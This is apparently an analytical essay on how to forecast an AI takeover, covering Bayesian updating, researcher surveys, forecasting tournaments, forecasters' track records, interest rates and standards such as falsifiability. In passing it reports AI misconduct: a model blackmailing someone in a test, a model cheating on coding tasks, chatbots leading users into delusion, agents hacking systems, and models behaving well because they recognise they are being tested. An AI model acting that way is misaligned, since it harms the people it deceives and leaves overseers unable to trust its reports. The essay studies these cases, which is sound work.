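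Since a takeover needs several things to be true at once, strong evidence for one of them can have a small effect on the whole forecast. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that advanced AI will be seriously misaligned, and a 4% chance of a rapid takeover if it is. For simplicity, she rules out a takeover by AI that is not misaligned, so her forecast is 2%. She then reads about the incidents and judges them nine times as likely if advanced AI will be misaligned as if it will not. Her odds of misalignment go from 1 to 1 up to 9 to 1, or 90%, and her forecast changes like this:

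$$0.5\times0.04=2\%\quad\longrightarrow\quad 0.9\times0.04=3.6\%$$

Her odds of a takeover have risen from 1:49 (2%) to about 1:27 (3.6%). Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9 for misalignment has a ratio of only about 1.8 for a takeover, because most futures with misaligned AI involve no takeover, and she would expect to see the same incidents in those futures. Even proof of misalignment could raise her forecast only to 4%.

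A second reader agrees with her about everything except the probability of misalignment, which he first put at 5%. His forecast starts at 0.2%. The same evidence raises his probability of misalignment to 32% and his forecast to 1.3%, more than six times what it was. The incidents should therefore matter most to sceptics who doubted that AI would pursue unintended aims, as Gowers once did, and much less to those who mainly doubt that software could hold on to power.

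These calculations leave the 4% unchanged, but the incidents could also justify changing it. The agents' hacking ability and the slow detection are reasons to raise it, while the new safeguards that OpenAI and AISI have promised are a reason to lower it. If the first reader decides that 8% is more realistic, her forecast becomes 7.2%. Slightly more than half of the proportional increase then comes from her new opinion about whether AI could take control and whether people would stop it in time.

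## Surveys, tournaments and the record of earlier forecasts

How much a reader should change her forecast after the incidents of 2026 depends on the probability she started with, and few readers have good grounds for theirs. They can consult the estimates of AI researchers and experienced forecasters. Several organisations have asked these groups, and the typical answers range from about one in a thousand to one in five. The answers differ partly because the organisations asked different people different questions, and partly because the respondents disagree.

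### What AI researchers believe

AI Impacts has run the best-known survey of AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 but published them in September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to people who had published at six leading conferences and journals in 2023. It received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580, after removing replies from people it had invited by mistake.

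The main question about risk asks how likely it is that future advances in AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18%. AI Impacts asks three versions of the question, and across all of them 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, while 26% gave at least 25%. At the other end, a quarter of the researchers gave 1% or less, according to Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*

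A rapid takeover would count as disempowerment, so a consistent respondent can't give it a higher probability than the figure she reported. She could give it a much lower one, because the question also covers losing control over the course of a century and extinction caused by people using AI as a weapon.

Only about a tenth of the people AI Impacts contacted took part. At the extreme, if none of the others would have given 10% or more, the roughly 760 people who did would make up less than 4% of those invited. The true share is probably much closer to 51%. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the 2023 invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. AI Impacts also paid participants, and 95% of those who answered one question reached the end. The 2023 median was 5%, both overall and among researchers who had given little or no thought to the social effects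 of smarter-than-human machines, so an influx of worried researchers can't explain the result.

This defence also weakens the survey as evidence. If people who have hardly thought about the subject give the same median as everyone else, many of the answers are first impressions. AI Impacts itself sees little reason to think the forecasts highly reliable. It values them mainly because they disprove the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried.

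The answers also change with the wording. Researchers gave 2042 as the year by which there is an even chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation, the year was 2098. The two dates are 56 years apart, although they should be close together because an occupation is a collection of tasks.

The risk questions have a similar problem. In 2023, one group of respondents estimated the probability that humans would fail to control advanced AI and that this would cause extinction or disempowerment. Their median was 10%. Another group estimated the probability of extinction or disempowerment from AI for any reason, and their median was 5%. AI Impacts assigned people to the versions at random, so no individual gave contradictory answers. But together the groups made the same mistake as the forecasters who thought about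 Poland, by giving a narrower outcome a higher probability than the broader one that includes it.

The doubling of the median between 2023 and 2024 therefore overstates the rise in concern. Respondents tend to give round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few of them change their minds. The mean for the same question rose only from about 16% to 18%.

The results depend even more on who answers. The organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard University asked their audience nearly the same question beforehand. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of about 50%, ten times the researchers' median in 2023, and suggests that this is partly because the audience had chosen to come. The AI Impacts sample may lean toward lower estimates. The AI Impacts team thinks it underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies,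 which now publish less at the conferences the sample is drawn from.

Some alarming figures concern disasters much smaller than an AI takeover. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks in three rounds. For 18 of the risks, they put the probability of catastrophic results by 2030 above 10%. But a loss of $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe, and a very bad cyberattack could cause that without any AI system taking control.

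Individual estimates are just as hard to compare. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several from the weeks after Coxon's resignation. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Despite his higher number, Williams could be the more optimistic of the two if he expects governments to act.

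Researchers who take the danger seriously don't all want to slow down. In the AI Impacts survey, 34% favoured faster progress over the next five years, 34% slower progress and 29% the current pace. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The difference could reflect a shift in opinion since 2024, or a different sample or question.

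Hanania argues that a layperson can usually trust experts when they agree, but that on this subject "the field can't agree on anything". He is right that there is no consensus. Still, the disagreement is evidence against any claim that the experts consider the danger negligible, or that they consider it certain.

### Does scepticism come from ignorance?

Proponents often suspect that sceptical researchers haven't read the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for evidence of this. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference. The 111 who answered said how well they knew four concepts from AI safety and four from machine learning, and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI.

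Most of them did not know the safety literature well. For instance, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and 21% knew it at least fairly well. Of those who knew the concept well, 29% thought that future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41% of the others. Of those who knew "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors) well, 15% agreed that people can always switch off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

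Field concludes that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. His data fit that explanation but support it only weakly. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in opinion (the square of the correlation). Worry could also lead to familiarity, since people who are worried about AI have more reason to read about AI safety. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, which also funded the survey. The safety researchers knew the vocabulary and were far more worried than the other respondents, and a small group like that can produce much of a weak correlation.

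Respondents could also know the idea without knowing the term for it. About half agreed that advanced AI systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control, though most of them could not have named the argument for this. The most worried respondents knew slightly less about machine learning, so each side could say the other lacked relevant knowledge.

In a small experiment, Field also randomly assigned participants to read one of four short passages, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news story about AI, and then asked for their opinions again. He found no significant difference between the groups. Only 87 people reached this stage, and they read for only a few minutes, so the experiment can't show whether studying the arguments thoroughly would change anyone's mind. To test that, researchers would need to have sceptics and proponents study each other's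 arguments for weeks.

### The existential-risk tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to improve predictions, brought together 80 experts on various dangers to humanity and 89 superforecasters for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Superforecasters earn the name through measured accuracy. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most of them finished in the top 2% in one year of a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence agency, and the others did very well on a public forecasting site.

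The participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and revised them. These were the medians for AI at the end:

| By 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years | 2.1% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts thought extinction was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did, and months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap. Individuals differed from one another far more than the two groups did. Excluding a few people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of estimates ranged from less than one in a million to 37%.

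Newspapers often report only one of the two medians. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) gives the tournament's estimate as nearly 3%, which was the AI experts' median. The Irish Times gives 0.38% and attributes it to superforecasters "and other experts".

The superforecasters earned their record mostly on political and economic questions that time settled within months or a few years, and often on events that were neither very likely nor very unlikely. Whether someone can tell a probability of 0.38% from one of 3% is much harder to check. Suppose a forecaster says 0.38% about 100 independent events whose true probability is 3%. The chance that none of them happens, so that she looks perfectly calibrated, is

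$$0.97^{100}\approx5\%$$

After only ten such events, the chance is 74%. An observer would need about a hundred resolved questions on very rare events to expose the error reliably, and nobody has such a record for technological disasters.

The philosopher Carissa Véliz thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth. The Irish Times also quotes her as saying that predictions vary widely "because we are clueless". If so, it's hard to see why she prefers one group's estimate.

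Several participants later complained about the discussions. Some said superforecasters knew little about AI, and one said the worried participants had only a superficial understanding of machine learning. The tournament also covered pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers, which left little time for each. The result might therefore reflect poor communication more than real disagreement.

### Where the disagreement lies

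To find out, the institute ran a second project in 2023, on AI alone. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to discover what divides them and what would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes the results. The participants were 11 "concerned" specialists and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters.

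Neither side moved much towards the other. At the end, the concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. In odds, that is 1 to 4 against about 1 to 832. To bring the typical sceptic round to the typical proponent's view, new evidence would need a likelihood ratio of about

$$\frac{1/4}{1/832}=208$$

The researchers considered four explanations for the gap.

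- They found little support for the idea that people had been inattentive or had misunderstood each other.
- They also found that different expectations about the next few years explained little of it. The two sides largely agreed about what AI would be like in 2030.
- They found more support for differences over the longer term, including how soon very powerful AI will arrive and how well society will adapt to it.
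- They found some evidence of a more general difference in outlook, because the sceptics trusted the historical frequency of disasters more than theoretical arguments about something new.

The second finding suggests that events are unlikely to settle the matter soon. One of the most informative questions the participants could find was whether independent testers would conclude before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the gap of twenty percentage points between their forecasts by only about one point.

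The two groups were much closer on a broader question. The sceptics gave a 30% probability that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. So the typical sceptic thought that AI could eventually do serious harm, but that a disaster this century was very unlikely.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, reached a similar conclusion without bringing anyone together. They took 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast, whose guests include many AI researchers and executives, and had language models break each guest's argument into premises and sort these into facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. They then compared every optimistic argument about extinction with every pessimistic one, 9,182 pairs in all, and identified the premises at which each pair first diverged.

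| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of the underlying disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 29% | 40% |
| Forecasts | 11% | 26% |
| Current facts | 39% | 19% |
| Values | 17% | 11% |

Definitions make up the small remainder. The two columns would match if people disagreed equally about everything they mentioned, but they disagreed more than expected about how AI will develop and what will cause what, and less than expected about facts and values. The disagreement between Yampolskiy and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who dismisses the danger, is typical. Both think extinction would be terrible, but LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, so that people can correct failures as they appear, while Yampolskiy thinks people would get no second chance after a failure of control.

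The study is less precise than its large number of pairs suggests, because they come from only 193 conclusions, 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic, though the researchers allowed for this in their statistics. Two people checked a sample of 200 extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but their check did not cover the later comparisons between arguments. Podcast guests also leave many of their values unstated, and the models had to infer more than two-fifths of the values. Koçak and colleagues point out in reply that the participants in the adversarial collaboration had months to bring up hidden values, and that the dispute there also turned out to be mainly about causes and forecasts.

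This counts against one form of the charges of denial and religious faith. Proponents and sceptics disagree mostly about what will happen rather than what they want, so evidence is relevant to their dispute, and an observer can compare how well each side has predicted AI so far.

### The sceptics' record

Some of the tournament's questions had early deadlines. In 2025 the institute published *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which compares the forecasts from 2022 with what had happened by the summer of 2025. For four questions about AI, participants had given these probabilities to the results that AI systems went on to achieve:

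| Result by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a set of exam questions from 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. On the Olympiad question, the experts gave the true outcome 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did, so by Bayes' rule the outcome favours the experts' view of AI progress by 3.7 to 1. Multiplying the ratios for all four questions gives about 65 to 1. That is far too strong, because multiplying treats the results as independent, when all four reflect the same surprise that language models improved faster than expected at nearly everything.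 Together, the results are stronger evidence than one alone but weaker than four independent ones.

More recent panels may be making the same mistake. The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts and superforecasters about AI. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, and expects it in 2050 if it does arrive. The definition is demanding, since the AI must outdo a very good professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Even so, the institute has written that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

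Readers can also misunderstand what such a panel predicts. The Forecasting Research Institute once reported that experts gave a 23% chance to rapid AI progress by 2030. It changed this after titotal and others objected, as the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP* records. The question had asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that progress had been rapid. Someone certain that the share will be 23% would answer "23%" while seeing no chance that a majority will say progress was rapid.

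Proponents most like to cite Pinker's record. Alexander quotes doubts about further progress that Pinker expressed in 2019, 2022 and 2023. The clearest case is from 2022. Marcus had noticed that GPT-2 and GPT-3 could not say how many trophies are on a table if someone puts down two and then adds another. Alexander predicted that larger models would overcome such failures, and Pinker guessed that they would not. GPT-4 answered the trophy question easily. In 2023 Pinker noted that models could not work out that a person alive in the morning and evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that AI would "improve exponentially".

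The trophy prediction was plainly wrong. The prediction about exponential improvement can't be scored because Pinker did not say what quantity would fail to grow, an omission he criticises in others. The examples are good evidence that Pinker misjudged language models, as he has since admitted. But Alexander chose them for a polemic, so they are a poor measure of how often sceptics in general are wrong.

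### The proponents' record

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, has one of the better records among proponents. In a forecast published in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he predicted $100 million training runs and American restrictions on the export of AI chips. When the AI Futures Project graded *AI 2027*'s predictions for 2025, it found that progress on the quantities it could measure had been about 65% as fast as predicted. A later check gave a figure closer to 75%.

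The scenario, published in April 2025, has AI surpassing the best human programmers 23 months later. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would take about 35 months, until March 2028, and at 75% about 31 months, until November 2027. That is a small error for a forecast of something so unusual. But the project graded its own forecast, and nobody has yet graded the more speculative part of the scenario, which contains the misaligned models and the takeover.

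Other forecasts by proponents of rapid progress did worse. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within about six months. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, an essay from late 2025, reports that when the time came he said this was true at Anthropic and some other companies. When pressed, he said it was true "on many teams, not uniformly". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says that Claude wrote over 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026. Amodei's prediction was therefore too early even for his own company, though he was right about the direction.

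The same essay accuses people who expect powerful AI soon of putting off the date whenever it approaches, as Elon Musk has done for years with self-driving cars. "AI 2027, which was actually AI 2028, is now AI 2029", its author writes. The team had disclosed the 2028 date. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion had moved to 2028 by the time the scenario came out, but he still thought 2027 was the single most likely year.

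A date that keeps receding can be a sign of bad forecasting, but some movement is normal. Imagine a forecaster who correctly believes that a breakthrough has a 10% chance of happening each year. The time by which it is as likely as not to have happened is

$$\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln 0.9}\approx6.6\text{ years}$$

A forecaster may say 2031 in 2025 and, if nothing has happened by 2028, say 2034. Her date moves back by one year every year, but she has made no mistake. Her critics should object if the date recedes faster than this without new evidence, or if she can predict that she will push it back next year, since she should then push it back now. The essay notes that the date for general AI on the forecasting site Metaculus moved from 2030 to 2033 in less than a year during 2025. Its author jokes that at this rate the date will have reached 2057 by 2033, and admits that the extrapolation is ridiculous.

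Since then, the dates have moved the other way. The AI Futures Project's forecasts went through this sequence:

- In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. HotNews' *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), which relays a report in The Guardian, gives the new dates as the early 2030s for coding and 2034 for superintelligence.
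- About three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's own median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.
- In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) made the dates slightly earlier again.
- In November 2026, the project published an update that appears in the references of *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) under the title "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

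This history refutes the claim that proponents only move their dates later, but it does not show that the latest date is right. A forecast that moves from 2028 to the early 2030s and then to 2027 within twenty months is uncertain by several years.

The last change followed a new report by METR. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says that many people revised their dates because of it. He agrees with the direction but worries that some of them now expect superintelligence in 2027. He puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in that year at somewhat under 50%. He also thinks they should have revised their dates months earlier, because the AI companies had already described how fast they were going. If he is right, the swing partly reflects how forecasters react to news, not only what they learned.

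Mowshowitz also reports a forecast by Paul Christiano, who said in November 2026 that AI is on course for very rapid progress, with a potential takeover within six to twelve months, and called for a pause. His claim about progress can be checked in late 2027. The claim about takeover will be harder to check, because he called it only a potential takeover, and that could have been correct even if none happens.

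### Market prices

People risk little by answering a survey or writing a blog post, so some economists prefer to look at where people put their money. Tyler Cowen has asked why people who expect an AI catastrophe don't bet against the stock market, for example by short selling, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back more cheaply. One answer is that such a bet pays only if prices fall while there is still time to collect and spend the winnings, which won't happen if investors notice nothing until the takeover succeeds.

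A better bet would be to borrow money now and enjoy it, since the borrower doubts that she will ever have to repay it. If many investors thought this way, their borrowing would push up interest rates. In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that long-term interest rates were too low for investors to be expecting transformative AI, whether it turned out well or badly. A standard simplified formula for the interest rate after inflation is

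$$r\approx\rho+h+\theta g$$

Here ρ is people's ordinary impatience, h is the yearly probability of extinction, g is the growth of consumption and θ measures how much people dislike having less now than later. People have less reason to save if they expect AI to make everyone rich, which raises the rate through g, or to kill everyone, which raises it through h.

The two effects differ greatly in size. A 10% chance of extinction within ten years is a little over 1% a year, so it would add about one percentage point to the interest rate even if every investor believed in it. Government borrowing and changes in central-bank policy can easily hide a change that small. An expected rise in growth from 2% to 10% a year would add eight points if θ is 1, which would be easy to see. Interest rates are therefore some evidence of whether investors expect an economic explosion, but very little evidence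 of whether they expect a takeover. People who expect a takeover also own too small a share of the world's wealth to move the rate much, and few lenders would let them borrow heavily against a future they don't expect to have.

Share prices are no clearer as evidence. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* describes a search for analysts' reports, none of which showed any sign that investors were counting on general AI. One commenter thought that the high prices of technology shares nevertheless implied at least a 10% chance of general AI. Another replied that the same prices could be justified by AI that merely made office workers much more productive.

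### From capabilities to takeover

The record on capabilities could matter to a takeover forecast because rapid progress may itself make a takeover more likely, and because people who predicted that progress may deserve more trust about everything else.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey of the institute's panel from May and June 2026, shortly before the attack on Hugging Face. The survey asked for the probability that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity within five years. The report gives the median expert's answer for two scenarios, one in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant and one in which it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work.

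| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Forecasters on both sides attributed the difference to faster progress leaving governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten people into acting before a larger one. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that AI will cause a smaller disaster, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, by 2050, compared with 62% for the experts.

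Suppose a reader adopts the experts' figures for 2100 as her own and at first gives rapid progress a 20% chance. Her overall probability of a catastrophe is 3.6%. The sceptics' poor record on AI tests then persuades her that rapid progress has an 80% chance:

$$0.2\times10\%+0.8\times2\%=3.6\%\quad\longrightarrow\quad0.8\times10\%+0.2\times2\%=8.4\%$$

Her forecast has more than doubled, so the sceptics' errors about speed matter. But even if she became certain of rapid progress, she would only reach 10%. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% must have other reasons, such as a belief that alignment is very hard, and test scores are not direct evidence about those. The figures also include catastrophes in which AI never takes control, and leave out takeovers that most people survive.

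The tournament offers the only direct evidence on the second way. The institute found no clear relation between participants' accuracy on the early questions and how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was. The best short-term forecasters included both worried and unworried people. The experts did better than the superforecasters on the AI questions, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all subjects.

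We would expect this if the two skills are different. A forecaster can predict a test score by extending a trend, and she finds out within a year or two whether she was right. To predict a takeover, she has to judge what aims future systems will have, whether they could overpower people who resist, and how people will respond to warnings. Pinker's mistake about trophies doesn't show whether he is right that engineers will keep AI under control, nor does Kokotajlo's success with chip exports show whether a system like Agent-4 would betray its makers.

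## Standards for telling a grounded scenario from a speculative one

A good record of predicting test scores doesn't qualify anyone to predict a takeover, so readers have to judge the takeover forecast itself. Some critics want the forecast to be falsifiable, while others want its probabilities to come from a reliable method or its supporters to carry the burden of proof. Each of these standards excludes some bad forecasts, but applying it strictly will also exclude warnings that people ought to hear.

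### Falsifiability

Heidy Khlaaf told CNN in September 2026, in an article carried by Scripps News, that "scientific claims require falsifiability precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments." A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would count against it. The article contrasts the forecast of extinction with Elon Musk's promise to put people on Mars in five to seven years. Anyone can ask whether his company has a Mars lander, which it does not, but it is harder to know what to ask about a takeover.

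Falsifiability is an odd standard for these forecasts if taken literally. The claim that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence is falsifiable, since someone could build it and people could survive, but testing the claim would mean taking that risk. Hubinger's figure of 10% and a sceptic's 0.1% are both compatible with either extinction or survival. Karl Popper, the philosopher who made falsifiability famous, knew that no observation strictly refutes a probability. He thought scientists should agree on when to treat a long run of results as a refutation, but there is no long run of AI takeovers to observe.

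*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* applies the standard in a more useful way. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who founded the AI company Mechanize, wrote it to answer critics who say that their work will destroy the world. They expect a theory about how AI systems acquire their aims to predict something about existing systems, but they don't demand that Yudkowsky and Soares produce an unfriendly superintelligence. If the theory predicts nothing until superintelligence arrives, they call it "functionally unfalsifiable". Proponents of the takeover forecast can accept this, because their natural reply to Khlaaf is that people can test a theory about future systems only through its earlier consequences. Astronomers can similarly test their theory of how the Sun will die by observing other stars.

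Yudkowsky and Soares do offer some earlier consequences of their theory. The online appendix to their book lists six kinds of AI misconduct, including a model that blackmailed someone in a test, a model that regularly cheated on coding tasks, and chatbots that led users into delusion. They write that their theory of "alien drives" predicts such cases, while the theory that it is easy to make AI nice does not. Barnett and his co-authors answer that blackmail and cheating are human vices, so the list fits a theory of "human drives" better.

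The list counts against the view that niceness comes easily. It doesn't show whether a model's aims are alien or human, because a model trained on human writing might misbehave in human-looking ways in either case. This distinction matters less to the takeover forecast than the essay implies, since, as one commenter pointed out, a human who became superintelligent would also be dangerous, probably because of selfish preferences.

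The essay by Barnett and his co-authors is more persuasive about good behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares write that a model's friendliness is weak evidence about its inner state, because developers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and his co-authors compare this reasoning to suspecting that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. She might, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence.

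Bayes' rule shows what Yudkowsky and Soares can and can't claim here. Suppose that a model with dangerous aims behaves well in 95% of tests and a safe model in 99%. One misdeed then has a likelihood ratio of 5 in favour of dangerous aims, and one good result has a ratio of 0.96. They are right that a single friendly answer means little. But good results add up:

$$5\times\left(\frac{0.95}{0.99}\right)^{39}\approx1$$

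If the tests are independent, 39 good results cancel out the evidence from one case of misconduct. A proponent of the takeover forecast who counts misconduct as evidence for dangerous aims must therefore count its absence as evidence against them. She can fairly reply that models often recognise tests and may behave well for that reason, but this makes her theory harder to test.

The two sides make different predictions about whether safety measures will keep working. According to the book, engineers must solve alignment while AI is still too weak to take over, and their solution must then work on the first try. According to the essay, there is a wide range between powerless and all-powerful, which includes organizations like Microsoft that would be hard to shut down but could not take over the world. AI systems will pass through that range too, on this view, and developers can correct faults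 along the way, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. If the book is right, fixes that work on one generation of models should start to fail on more capable ones, whereas if the essay is right, each generation should be at least as easy to control as the last.

Sceptics also have to accept the result of such a comparison. Another commenter complained that when researchers demonstrate bad behaviour in an AI, people dismiss the experiment as artificial. The complaint is unfair to critics who identify a flaw in the experiment. But if someone blames every incident on a badly designed test, whatever the details, no incident could count as evidence against their view.

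### Reliable probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor make a different objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology. They argue that estimates of extinction risk are guesses and that governments should not act on them. A forecaster can normally justify a probability by pointing to past cases, as insurers do with the accidents of similar drivers, or by deriving it from a theory. People have tried to use animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes for AI, but none of these shows whether anyone can build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

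Asteroids show what a well-founded estimate of an unprecedented disaster requires. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to extrapolate how often large ones occur. They use data from nuclear tests to help calculate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin the world's harvests. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government.

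Forecasters therefore have to rely on judgement, and they differ widely. In the existential-risk tournament of 2022, a quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave answers too low to tell from zero on the tournament's graph.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that track records can't show whom to trust. They imagine a forecaster F who always states the true probability, and a forecaster G who does the same except that she never goes below 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so G's habit affects only one event in a hundred. Under the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened, F's average advantage is only about 0.0001 per event. The variance of the scores is about 0.1, so for the advantage to stand out from chance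 over N events,

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1}{N}}\ll0.0001,\qquad\text{so}\qquad N\gg10^{7}$$

Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that it would take about a hundred million questions to detect a forecaster who exaggerates the probability of rare events. The number is so large partly because the two forecasters they compare answer different questions, few of them about rare events. If both answered the same questions, all about events with a true probability below 1%, about a thousand would be enough. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far in calling such exaggeration undetectable, though nobody has that long a record on such events.

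Some critics suspect that p(doom) estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment to the cause. The logarithmic score also discourages forecasts of 0%, because the penalty is infinite if the event then happens. These are reasons to expect a bias, but they don't show how large it is.

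A product manager at Metaculus answered them in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, which defends probabilities partly because they make it possible to see who predicts AI progress accurately. There is also a more basic reply, which is that a government has to act on some view of the risk even if it refuses to name a number. Let p be the probability of extinction, f the fraction of it that a policy would remove, V the value of what would be lost, and C the cost of the policy. The policy is worth its cost if

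$$p>\frac{C}{f\,V}$$

Suppose that V is eight billion lives at $1 million each. Research that costs $10 billion and removes a tenth of the risk is worthwhile if p is above 0.00125%. A pause in AI development that costs $10 trillion and removes half of the risk is worthwhile only if p is above 0.25%. All of these figures except the number of people are invented. An official could fund the research without a precise estimate. But if she rejects the pause because it costs too much, she is acting as though the risk were below 0.25%. The tournament's superforecasters said 0.38% and the sceptics in the later project said 0.12%, so their estimates support opposite decisions about the pause even though both groups consider extinction very unlikely.

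Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help across a wide range of risk levels, including a negligible one, and the calculation supports that recommendation. But they also claim that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. Aryeh Englander, commenting on the essay, asked whether the uncertainty applies in both directions. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can be so confident about what would raise it. They also use a number of their own. When Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%, they joked that this was about a thousand times too high for an optimist, which puts the limit near 0.015%.

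### Burden of proof and Pascal's mugging

Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. They argue that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. For the same reason, they do not examine why estimates of the risk might be too low, and would do so only if someone used a low estimate to justify restrictive policies.

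Proponents can appeal to a different principle, the one that requires drug companies to show that a medicine is safe before they sell it. If AI could kill people who never agreed to the risk, its developers should likewise have to show that it won't. This principle also protects freedom, but for the people a technology might harm rather than the people who want to build it.

Irreversible harm is a reason to prefer the second principle, because conclusive proof of a takeover would come too late to act on. But governments that act too soon can commit themselves to measures that don't work. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this trade-off the "evidence dilemma" in *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

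The burden of proof, whoever carries it, concerns what to do rather than what to believe. A juror who thinks a defendant is probably guilty must still acquit him if she has a reasonable doubt. Similarly, someone could believe a takeover has a 5% chance and still think the evidence doesn't justify a ban, or believe it has a 0.5% chance and think companies should have to prove their systems safe. So a sceptic who says that proponents haven't met their burden hasn't shown that the forecast is false.

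If the size of a possible disaster could make up for any lack of evidence, anyone could justify a demand by imagining a large enough disaster. Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging in 2007, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of infinite happiness makes it rational to believe in God. In Bostrom's version, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a fantastic reward. Pascal doesn't believe him, but however small a probability Pascal gives the promise, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make up for it.

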